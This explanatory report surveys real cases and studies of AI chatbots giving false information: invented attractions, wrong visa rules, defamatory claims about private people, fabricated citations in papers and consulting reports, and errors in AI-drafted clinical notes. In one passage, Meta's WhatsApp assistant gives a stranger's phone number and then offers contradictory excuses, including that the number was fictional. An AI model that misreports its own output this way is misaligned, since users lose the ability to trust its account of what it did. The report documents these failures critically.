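An invented fact published this way is in some ways more dangerous to a reader than one in a chatbot's answer. The article appeared on a real tour operator's site, next to real attractions, and without a chatbot's usual warning that it can make mistakes. The only clue was that the same list of hot springs included Liaweenee, which it described as the coldest place in Australia. A chatbot that searched the web while the article was online could also have recommended Weldborough, but it would have been copying a false source rather than inventing anything.

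Anne Hardy, a tourism researcher at Southern Cross University in Australia, told CNN that 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes. CNN doesn't name the research behind this number, and it could include itineraries with only one wrong opening time among many details. Hardy warns more specifically about day walks. She has seen chatbots and similar tools get their length, difficulty and weather badly wrong, and some of Tasmania's walks have no phone signal.

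### Visa advice

Entry rules are a bad subject for a chatbot. They depend on the traveller's nationality, they change at short notice, and pages with the old rules stay online for years.

In August 2025 the Spanish influencer Mery Caldass asked ChatGPT whether she needed a visa for Puerto Rico. It correctly said no, but Puerto Rico follows US immigration rules, and Spaniards must apply online for a travel authorisation, the ESTA, before they fly. She and her partner didn't have one, so they couldn't board. View from the Wing's *Travel Influencer Asked ChatGPT If She Needed A Visa* pointed out that she posted video from a Bad Bunny concert in Puerto Rico the next day, so she had presumably got her authorisation and taken a later flight. NDTV's *Influencer Couple Misses Dream Vacation Flight After Following ChatGPT Advice* had reported that the holiday was over before it began.

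ChatGPT invented nothing in that exchange, at least as she reported it. It answered her question but didn't mention the ESTA she needed, an omission that Wachter and colleagues would class as careless speech. It might have mentioned the ESTA if she had asked a broader question, such as what a Spaniard needs to enter Puerto Rico.

In March 2025 ChatGPT told Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, that he didn't need a visa for Chile. He did need one, and he was stranded at an airport and missed a conference, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry in a public list of AI incidents. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated". An Australian minister, Matt Thistlethwaite, repeated the story in August 2026, but he too knew it from Pollard's post on social media. The only evidence is therefore Pollard's account, though nobody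 seems to have disputed it. It isn't clear whether ChatGPT made up the exemption or repeated an old one.

Daniel Ross, a British travel writer, was in Medellín, Colombia, a few hours before a flight to Honduras when he typed a question about visas into Google. He read in the AI answer at the top of the results that UK citizens could visit for 90 days without one, and took a screenshot. At the airport, the airline refused to give him a boarding pass. He checked the British government's travel page and learned that he needed a visa, which he could get only by visiting a Honduran embassy.

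In *I Trusted AI for Visa Advice and Was Denied Boarding*, Ross puts his loss at $457, after changing one flight, buying another, abandoning a third and paying for a hotel in Panama. He also spent 17,000 hotel points. He would have lost another $326 if his hotel in Honduras hadn't refunded a nonrefundable booking. His card's travel insurance doesn't cover visa mistakes.

The visa advice that stranded Ross was false when he read it, but Google's AI probably didn't invent it. Honduras had introduced visas for British visitors in retaliation for a British visa requirement on Hondurans, as the Cayman Compass reported when the plan was new, so plenty of older pages would have said that Britons didn't need one. The rule has since changed back, and British citizens can again visit for 90 days without a visa from 31 October 2026, according to the UK government's *Entry requirements* page for Honduras.

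A chatbot that declined to guess would spare people invented rules but not necessarily outdated ones, because the model may have good evidence for an old rule and no sign that it has lapsed. The official page would have given Ross the correct rule whether the chatbot's version was invented or outdated. He normally used that page, and when he finally opened it at the check-in desk, he got his answer at once.

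Many people are exposed to this sort of error. The Australian foreign ministry surveyed 2,000 Australians aged 18 to 30 in May 2026, and one in three had used AI to plan travel abroad, Thistlethwaite said in DFAT's *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily* (2026). Most also used other sources. Google was the most common, at 68%, though a Google search now often begins with an AI answer, as Ross found. The minister named one stranded traveller. He would presumably have had more examples if wrong visa advice often led to refused boarding, but the ministry hears only about people who ask for help or go viral.

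### Refunds, phone numbers and a missing feature

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Moffatt booked at full price and applied for the discount six days later.

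Air Canada refused. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after the journey. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon, which Moffatt turned down.

Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have read the linked page, saying that a customer has no reason to think one part of a company's site is more reliable than another.

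The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages look about $20 too low. The two fares Moffatt paid add up to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 given in the decision, and the discounted outward fare comes to $464.23, not $474.23. People make mistakes too, as defenders of chatbots often say, but the decision sets out its working line by line, so anyone can find the mistakes with a calculator, and few chatbot answers can be checked that way.

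*Moffatt* is weak evidence of AI hallucination, though it often comes up in discussions of the subject. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. Many company chatbots at the time picked from answers that staff had written in advance, so a person may have written the false rule.

Rivers based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with its customer. If the same false rule had come from ChatGPT, Moffatt would probably have had nobody to claim from, because Air Canada would have promised nothing and OpenAI's terms place the risk of relying on an answer on the user. The law therefore protects people better from errors by a company's own chatbot, whose scope is narrow, than from errors by general assistants that answer questions about every company.

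Companies can't control what a general assistant tells their customers. In 2025, Adrian Holovaty, the founder of the music-learning website Soundslice, noticed that users were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations to a tool meant for photographs of sheet music. The screenshots contained plain-text guitar tablature. ChatGPT had been telling people that Soundslice could turn this tablature into sound, a feature it had never had. New users were arriving with a false idea of the product and leaving disappointed. Soundslice decided to build the feature rather than post notices denying that it existed.

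That is about the best outcome an invented fact can have, since the company made it true. Holovaty was still uneasy about developing features in response to misinformation. Soundslice could add the feature only because it was small and useful, and a pub owner has no similar way to make an invented hot spring real.

When a chatbot gives out a wrong phone number, it can harm the person whose number it is. In June 2025 the *Guardian* reported that a man waiting for a train in northern England had asked Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp for the helpline number of the train operator TransPennine Express. The assistant gave him the number of a property executive in Oxfordshire who had no connection with railways. When the man objected, it gave several contradictory explanations, including that the number was fictional. Meta said that the number was on the executive's own website and began with the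 same five digits as the real helpline.

The model may therefore have reproduced a number from its training data, or it may have started with the first digits of the real helpline number and filled in the rest with likely digits, which happened to produce someone's number. The caller lost a few minutes. The executive had more to fear, because he couldn't know how many other people the assistant had given his number to.

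### False statements about real people

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, describes himself as a "regular person" and has no public profile, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and had tried to murder a third. It also invented a 21-year prison sentence, Fortune (2025) reported.

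The answer did get Holmen's home town and the number and sex of his children right, and The Decoder noted that nobody could explain where those details came from. The crime looks like an invented fact in the strict sense, since no report of such a crime by him existed to copy. The 21-year prison sentence also fits a pattern, as it is Norway's usual maximum. The correct details make the story worse for Holmen, because a neighbour who knew about the children might believe a story that a stranger would have no reason to believe.

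On 20 March 2025 the Vienna privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. It relies on a rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law, that personal data must be accurate. Such a complaint doesn't require proof that anyone believed the story or that he lost money because of it, so it suits a private person better than a libel suit. One of noyb's lawyers said that a "tiny" disclaimer about mistakes "clearly isn't enough", according to Dawn (2025).

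By then ChatGPT had gained web search and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb said the false information was still in the system. That claim is hard to test, because the model may have invented the murders only when he asked. If so, there is no record to correct, and ChatGPT could still make a false claim about him when it answers without searching, perhaps naming a different crime. The GDPR gives people the right to have false data about them corrected, and noyb had already complained in Austria that OpenAI can't do this.

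*Walters v. OpenAI* tested the other legal route, defamation. In 2023, a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary falsely linked Mark Walters, a radio host, to embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 the court ruled against him without a trial, on three separate grounds.

The court's reasoning about disclaimers matters most for other chatbots. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as "describing actual facts" about the person. The court asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. He had seen repeated warnings, and he knew that his version's training text ended before the foundation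 filed its suit. He also sat on the foundation's board, and within about 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false. The court held that such a reader wouldn't have taken the accusation as fact without trying to verify it.

On the second ground, fault, Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would produce falsehoods. The court answered that this would make even a careful developer liable for every error, which is not what negligence means. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and he called no one to rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors. As a public figure, he also had to meet the stricter test of "actual malice", roughly that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. On the third ground, damages, Walters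 conceded that he had suffered none.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman thought the suit was too weak to teach much, but he noted two points that could matter later. If disclaimers alone can defeat a claim, there will be no more libel cases about chatbots. And if courts judge negligence by industry practice, OpenAI more or less sets its own standard.

Walters's strongest argument was about disclaimers. He compared OpenAI to "the neighborhood gossip" who says she doesn't know whether something is true and then repeats it anyway, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. The law doesn't normally excuse a gossip for that. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, supported the ruling, arguing that it gives companies a reason to warn users repeatedly and to work on reducing errors (AEI, 2025). It also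 noted that a newspaper that printed the same falsehood would be easier to sue. A victim therefore has a remedy if the press spreads the story, but not if employers or neighbours each hear it from a chatbot in private.

The court's reasoning depends heavily on Riehl, but few people who look up a new colleague know where a model's training text ends. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, a British lawyer's review a year after the ruling, Tedone (2026) doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust chatbots more. As chatbots become more reliable, it becomes more reasonable to believe them, so a warning gives the company less protection when they are wrong.

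Tedone thinks an English court would probably have rejected the claim too, but because claimants there must show serious harm, which is difficult when the only reader didn't believe the statement. However, Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's briefing on American law, says that showing an answer to even one user may count as publication if the law treats the AI company as the speaker.

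Unlike in Walters's case, readers believed a falsehood about the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac and acted on it. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by MacIsaac after Google's AI summary falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. MacIsaac said the summary had confused him with another man who shared his surname. Google corrected it, and the First Nation apologised and said he would be welcome to play in future.

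If his explanation is right, the crimes in that summary were real but someone else's, and the software attached them to the wrong man, much as Bing had mixed up the troubles of Boris Johnson and Donald Trump. Training a model not to guess might not prevent this kind of error, because real pages about a real conviction are good grounds for high confidence. An apology can make up for a lost concert, but it can't reach everyone who read the summary and simply didn't book him.

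### What turns an error into a loss

Apart from the damage to reputations, the losses in these cases are mostly small, such as a few hundred dollars, a night in the wrong city or an afternoon's detour. This fits the view that ordinary chat needs only light rules, but nobody keeps a count of such cases comparable to Charlotin's database of court rulings, and a person who loses €140 on a nonexistent canyon has little reason to report it.

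The size of an error doesn't reliably predict how much harm it causes. Caldass and Ross both read that they didn't need a visa. Caldass got the more accurate answer, but she recovered faster because she could fix her paperwork online, while Ross needed an embassy. Pollard couldn't recover what he lost, because his conference was on a fixed date that had passed. A voter who is given last year's deadline is in the same position.

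Distance can also make an error more harmful. A wrong closing time for a ropeway is a nuisance to someone at the bottom of the mountain, who can read the sign and make other plans, but it could be an emergency for someone at the top after dark. Paying in advance also increases the harm, because getting the money back depends on the goodwill of others who did nothing wrong, such as the hotel in Honduras.

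A user who knows all this can at least look up the visa rule before paying for the flight. The property executive in Oxfordshire, Holmen and MacIsaac couldn't protect themselves this way, because a warning beneath an answer is addressed to the person who asked the question. The executive and MacIsaac hadn't asked the question that did the harm, and Holmen couldn't know who else had asked the same question he did.

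## Whether people notice

A warning beneath an answer helps only if the reader then checks the answer. Most people say they do, at least sometimes. In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Of these, 39 said they never verified its answers and 14 said they always did. The other 94.7% said they verified some answers, which could include both someone who checks every medical answer and someone who once checked an answer about a film.

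Users notice some errors. In the same survey, 81% said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, though a third of those said it happened rarely. Some learn to check from experience. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a study of everyday chatbot users, found that the prompts for checking people mentioned most were mathematical errors and made-up references. But a survey can't count the errors people missed, so researchers have run experiments in which they know which answers are wrong.

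### Who checks

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with a chatbot's answer and links, and three of the six answers each person saw were wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for each question they got right. They could question the chatbot further, press a web search button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

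Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on habit. 82 people visited at least one ordinary website for each of the six questions, while 63 never visited any. The chatbot's accuracy had no measurable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. People checked less if they generally trusted chatbots, and more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot.

When the chatbot was wrong, people who felt they knew the topic did worse than those who didn't. People who knew more about how chatbots work did better.

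The makers advise people to open the links in an answer, but the chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. The search button next to the chatbot probably drew some people away from the links. The experiment may also overstate how much people check in daily life, because it paid participants for right answers and gave them a search tool. Yazan and colleagues also excluded some participants who rushed through and copied every answer from the chatbot.

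### Whether a wrong answer looks wrong

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested whether 5,151 American chatbot users could spot suspicious answers. Each person studied a screenshot of one question and answer for at least 30 seconds and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. The wrong answers contained serious errors, such as advice to water a snake plant every day, which would probably kill it, and a starting dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol that was five times too high.

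Right answers scored 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. The researchers had also added a label or phrase expressing high or low confidence to some screenshots, whether the answer was right or wrong. Answers marked high-confidence scored 3.77 and those marked low-confidence 3.62, so these markings affected people's ratings about as much as the answers' accuracy did.

People were a little more sceptical of the medical answers, whether these were right or wrong. That caution is sensible, but it doesn't help people identify specific errors, such as a wrong dose. Participants had no particular reason to look anything up, so the experiment measures first impressions. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes a chatbot, when they did the study.

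A team led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers also found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are (UC Irvine, 2025). In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people answered questions with and without help. In the group that saw a model's answers and its stated confidence, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9%, but people's average confidence in their own answers rose from 68.5% to 84.5%. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 6 points to about 15.

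This result partly supports both the makers and their critics. The model's help made people better informed, as Amodei's defenders would expect, but it also made them see less reason to check.

### Links, warnings and tone

Links make people trust an AI answer more, even when the links are broken or invented. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) gave 4,927 American adults search answers on subjects such as inflation, gun control and vaccines. Some saw Google's AI answers with links, and others saw them without. Links made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them with a friend. Broken or invented links increased trust and willingness to share as much as valid ones did. The effect was larger for people without a college degree.

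In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues let 303 people ask ChatGPT anything they liked, then added zero, one or five citations to the answers (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). For some participants, the researchers took the citations at random from other people's questions. Random citations still raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

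Participants moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. Counting this as checking is very generous, since an address doesn't show whether the page supports the answer. People who had looked at a random citation still rated their trust in the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average. The average for answers without citations was 7.73, and the difference could be due to chance. Seeing an irrelevant source seems to have removed the extra trust that a citation brings, but it didn't make people distrust the answer.

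The results of the two experiments differ on whether bad links increase trust as much as good ones. This is probably because a random address can look wrong at a glance, while readers have to open an invented one to discover the problem.

Warnings about particular passages lower people's trust in the whole answer. Li and Aral highlighted text in orange where the model's confidence was low, and people trusted the answer less. When they added green highlighting where confidence was high, people still trusted the answer less than one with no highlighting. People also trusted the same information less when told that AI had produced it. This general caution protects people from wrong answers but makes them doubt right ones too.

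"Confidence" also means different things to different people. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users before their survey. Some took a confidence score to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to mean the share of the answer that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

There is less evidence that general notices work. Li and Aral tested Google's explanation of how its AI search works, including its pros and cons. On average it had no effect on trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, perhaps because it told them that high-quality web results reduce hallucination. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes the effectiveness of the standard disclaimer beneath a chatbot's answers as uncertain. Users can't tell from the disclaimer which answers to check,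 because, as the paper points out, the same words appear with many kinds of answer.

A chatbot's tone also affects whether people notice its errors. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants got a chatbot that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than participants who got a neutral chatbot. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds that people also rely too much on confidently worded answers. One suggested reason models sound confident is that developers train them on people's preferences, and people prefer answers that sound certain.

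### Readers who are trained to check

Even scholars can miss invented references, though they ought to be much better at noticing them: they know their field, their names are on the paper, and editors and reviewers read it before publication. Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for healthcare at Columbia University, submitted a paper with an invented reference that an AI tool had silently added while polishing the text. "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," he told Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*. The journal asked about the reference before publication.

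*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from Cornell University, is the largest study of how often such references get through. It examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four sources: the preprint servers arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers.

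The researchers first searched for each reference's title in two large scholarly databases and matched 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove items that weren't academic works and correct badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched for those in Google Scholar.

Some real works always fail such a search, so the team didn't label any single reference as fake. The share of unmatched references was roughly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the team treated that level as the normal rate of error and attributed the rise since then to AI. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use also had more unmatched references, which supports the attribution but doesn't prove it.

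The researchers estimate that there were 146,932 nonexistent references across the four collections in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. Nearly two-thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they scaled up their count from a 10% sample.

Fake references are hard to notice because they are thinly spread. The share of papers with at least one rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection, but papers with half or more of their references unmatched remained rare outside SSRN. If one reference in a list of 50 is fake, a reader who checks five at random has only a 10% chance of finding it.

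Topaz's near miss led him to run his own audit, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026. Bove reports that Topaz's team examined 97 million references in PubMed Central. One paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Publishers had not retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

The two audits show the same trend but on very different scales. Topaz's team found just over 4,000 fabricated references in total, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. Topaz's team counted references it had individually identified as fabricated. Zhao's method also picks up anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022, such as real papers whose titles a chatbot had reworded.

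A third count suggests that the higher estimate is closer. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), *Nature*'s news team and the company Grounded AI screened just over 4,000 publications from 2025. The reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that didn't seem to exist. That is about one in 60 of those screened, and there may be more among the publications they didn't check. However, their sample covers all subjects, while Topaz's covers only biomedicine.

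### What gets past the gatekeepers

Zhao and colleagues also estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. Checking reference lists isn't the moderators' job, but the papers they reject have about 4.5 times the rate of nonexistent references as the papers they accept, presumably because papers with invented references tend to have other faults.

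The team then compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained. The comparison includes only papers that journals accepted, so it understates how often peer review catches fake references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references. Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software, says its tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work.

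Authors who cite nonexistent works tend to have published less, and these citations are most common among those who write alone or in small teams. Inexperienced authors probably find a fake harder to recognise, and a small team has fewer people to catch it.

Many invented references name authors who don't seem to exist. When the authors are real, they tend to be well known, with on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors cited in comparable real references. Male names are also more common. A famous name probably makes a fake more convincing, because readers don't expect to know every paper a leading researcher has written.

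Sometimes the researcher named in a faulty citation is the first to notice it. The French computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac received an alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference listed it as published in *Nature*. One of the dental paper's authors said the team had used ChatGPT to find references and had "independently reviewed and verified" them all, but this corrupted one had slipped in during drafting.

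### What this says about ordinary users

The audits show that expertise and a warning aren't enough to stop every invented reference. They can't show what share people catch, because they include only the errors that everyone missed. If a scholar deletes nine fakes and overlooks one, only the overlooked one appears in the data. The same is true of court filings and of the requests that reach libraries.

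Zhao and colleagues argue that invented material is easiest to catch in science, which has searchable databases and several rounds of review, and that other fields are probably worse at catching it. Ordinary users are probably also worse at catching invented references, since someone who asks a chatbot for a reading list has no reviewer and may not know that a free scholarly database exists.

Nobody reviews the answer to a pub quiz question, but there is also much less reason to check it, so skipping the check is often sensible. Users can also test an answer by acting on it. Someone who tries to borrow an invented book will learn that it's missing. Many scholars avoid this test, since they can cite a paper without opening it. But when the answer concerns a visa or a mountain ropeway, users who act on it may discover the error too late.

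### Checks that work

Users can't realistically check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite research that found claims worth checking in 88% of chatbot messages in information-seeking conversations. Because wrong answers look so much like right ones, the harm a mistake could do is a better guide to what to check than a feeling that something is off.

For references, Naser's audit in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* allows a rough comparison of three checks:

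| Result of the check | Share of references that were real |
|---|---|
| Software found a close match in scholarly databases | 75 of 75 |
| Software found no close match | 8 of 75 |
| One model gave it in at least two of three attempts | 89% |
| One model gave it in only one of three attempts | 29% |
| Three or more models gave it | 96% |
| Two models gave it | 87% |
| Only one model gave it | 17% |

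For the first two rows, another model searched the web to check whether the references were real. In the other rows, a reference counts as real if the databases confirmed it.

Looking up the title is the best of the three, and it takes less than a minute. *Nature*'s reporters began with the link or DOI. If that failed, they searched the web and then the archive of the journal named in the citation. The last step matters because a good fake looks real at a glance. One fake citation that Naddaf and Quill examine names three real psychologists who have published together, a suitable journal, and plausible volume and page numbers. Its DOI starts like the journal's real DOIs but leads nowhere.

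A search can miss a real work. Of the 100 publications that *Nature*'s reporters checked, 22 had genuine references that the software had wrongly flagged. A search can also return a work that doesn't exist, because Google Scholar lists some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these that match no real publication. To confirm that a work exists, the searcher needs to find the work itself, on a publisher's site or in a library catalogue.

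Asking again and comparing models help narrow down a long list. Copied references probably inflate both scores, since several models would pick the same papers from Naser's lists. Comparing chatbots from different companies should work better than comparing two from the same company. The lists of titles from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano overlapped more than twice as much as those of most other pairs, so the two may also share mistakes.

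A second chatbot is a weaker check on facts than it seems. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted other AI tools got more questions right overall, while those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites did not. But the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot had been right; when it had been wrong, consulting other AI tools made no significant difference. The researchers had also chosen questions on which search results tend to mislead, which put web search at a disadvantage. An official page, where one exists, is still the better check for something like a visa rule or a voting deadline.

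None of these methods catches misattribution, which only reading the source can expose.

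## How the stakes compare with business reports and clinical care

An error in a consultant's report can embarrass a government, and one in a patient's record can lead to injury. Most wrong chatbot answers about hot springs or opening hours do far less damage, which is the main reason to worry more about business and medicine. But companies and hospitals pay people to check documents before anyone acts on them, while a person who asks a chatbot about a ropeway has to check the answer alone.

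The table gives the usual case in each setting.

| | Consultant's report | AI-drafted clinical note | Everyday chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks before anyone acts | The firm's reviewers, then the client | The clinician who signs the note | Only the user |
| Cost of one error | Part of the fee, a reputation, sometimes a bad policy | Usually nothing, occasionally a serious injury | Usually nothing or a few dollars |
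| Can it be undone? | Usually, with a corrected version | The note can, but an injury often can't | Usually, unless a deadline has passed or someone is hurt |
| How many people meet it | The client and anyone who quotes the report | One patient and the staff who treat them | One user at a time, among a billion |
| Can anyone trace it? | Yes, if the report is public | Often, through the patient's record | Rarely, unless the user kept the chat |
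| Who pays | The firm, at least in part | The patient first, then perhaps the hospital or an insurer | The user |

The checks in the first two columns work less well than the table suggests.

### Two consulting reports

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired Deloitte, a Big Four accounting and consulting firm, to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about 440,000 Australian dollars (US$290,000), and the 237-page report came out in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited a book he had never heard of by Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor at his university. He told the Associated Press (2025) he knew at once that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret".

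Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom-of-information law describe several kinds of bad reference. Crawford confirmed that two books attributed to her didn't exist, though she had written blog posts with similar titles. Deloitte had cited one of the books on five pages. An article by another academic, Carolyn Adams, also seemed not to exist. An article by Terry Carney was real but had the wrong title, and the academic who complained said Deloitte had cited it to support a point about software design when it was about conditions on welfare.

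Deloitte had also misdescribed a Federal Court case and included an invented quotation from the judge. Rudge found up to 20 errors and considered this one the most serious, because the government had in effect bought an audit of whether it was obeying the law. Tadros and Karp (2025) report in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the corrected version dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes.

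The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used it for summarising the court case and "completing and formatting citations", which it regarded as part of publishing. It accepted that these two uses had probably caused the errors. Completing a citation means supplying missing details, which a language model may invent. Deloitte first told the department that it had merely transcribed some references badly. It mentioned the role of AI in a letter to a different department.

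The corrected report adds a passage disclosing the use of AI. But Deloitte says the passage covers the agreed technical work, which isn't where the errors came from.

Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract, a refund the department confirmed to CFO Dive. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department hadn't caught the errors either, and learned of them from a journalist. Publication exposed the errors because it put the report in front of someone who knew the people it cited.

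Deloitte and the department maintain that the findings and recommendations still stand. They may be right, since the review was largely about how a computer system behaved. If so, the invented books did little harm, but only because the findings didn't depend on them. Rudge called such citations "tokens of legitimacy". People on welfare had the most to lose from a bad review, but they had no contract with Deloitte and would have received no refund. There is no evidence that any of them lost a payment because of these errors.

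The following month Fortune (2025) reported fabricated research in a second Deloitte report, which had cost a Canadian government more than a million dollars.

KPMG, another of the Big Four, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025. The report described how companies around the world were using AI "agents", programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In June 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for finding false citations, published *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a check of all 45 references in the report. GPTZero rated five as accurate, though its notes mention a wrong year or author for three of them. Another 28 probably referred to a real source but had a reworded title or other false details, and 12 were too vague or garbled to trace.

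Most of KPMG's references were corrupted rather than fabricated. The misattributions are harder to excuse than the corrupted references, which the firm might have blamed on careless formatting. GPTZero found a likely source for 33 of the references and compared each with the claim it was meant to support. The source supported the claim in 12 cases, partly supported it in 7 and didn't support it in 14. A case study about AI agents at the Dutch telecoms company KPN relied on an article in which the "agents" were human staff. Another case study described AI agents at a Japanese railway company and cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

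UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about them in a report, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, and KPMG withdrew the report. GPTZero inferred from the pattern of errors that KPMG had used an AI research tool, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

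KPMG's report had been online for more than seven months by then. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated its claims, and GPTZero showed ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report. A consumer who asked either chatbot about AI in business could therefore have received KPMG's errors with a link to a respectable source. KPMG had written the report to attract clients, so there was no fee to refund.

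In July 2026 GPTZero also flagged fake footnotes in four reports from PwC's Middle East branch, according to the OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026). GPTZero had already reported invented citations at Ernst & Young, so all of the Big Four firms have now been implicated. These cases show that even expensive firms may not check their sources, but they don't show how common the problem is, because GPTZero publishes only the reports it flags.

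### AI-drafted clinical notes

Hospitals and clinics have encountered the problem mostly with AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Although a scribe works from the conversation, it sometimes adds things nobody said.

In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, tried a scribe and rated 356 of its drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, sorted the errors as follows:

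| Error in the draft | Share of drafts | Share with a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Something important missing | 18% | 2% |
| Invented content | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| A real remark included by accident or credited to the wrong person | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Biased wording or selection | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Altogether, 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could have done serious harm. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another told a patient with a sore ankle to start taking aspirin, which was not the doctor's plan.

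All of these notes were drafts that the doctors were supposed to correct. But among 960 notes for which the software company supplied editing data, the doctors left 14.9% exactly as the scribe wrote them. If dangerous errors were as common in those notes as in the rest, about 8 in every 1,000 notes would have entered the records unedited with a dangerous error. The total number entering the records with a dangerous error could be lower, because doctors may have left some drafts alone after checking that they were correct, or higher, because doctors may have missed errors in the drafts they edited.

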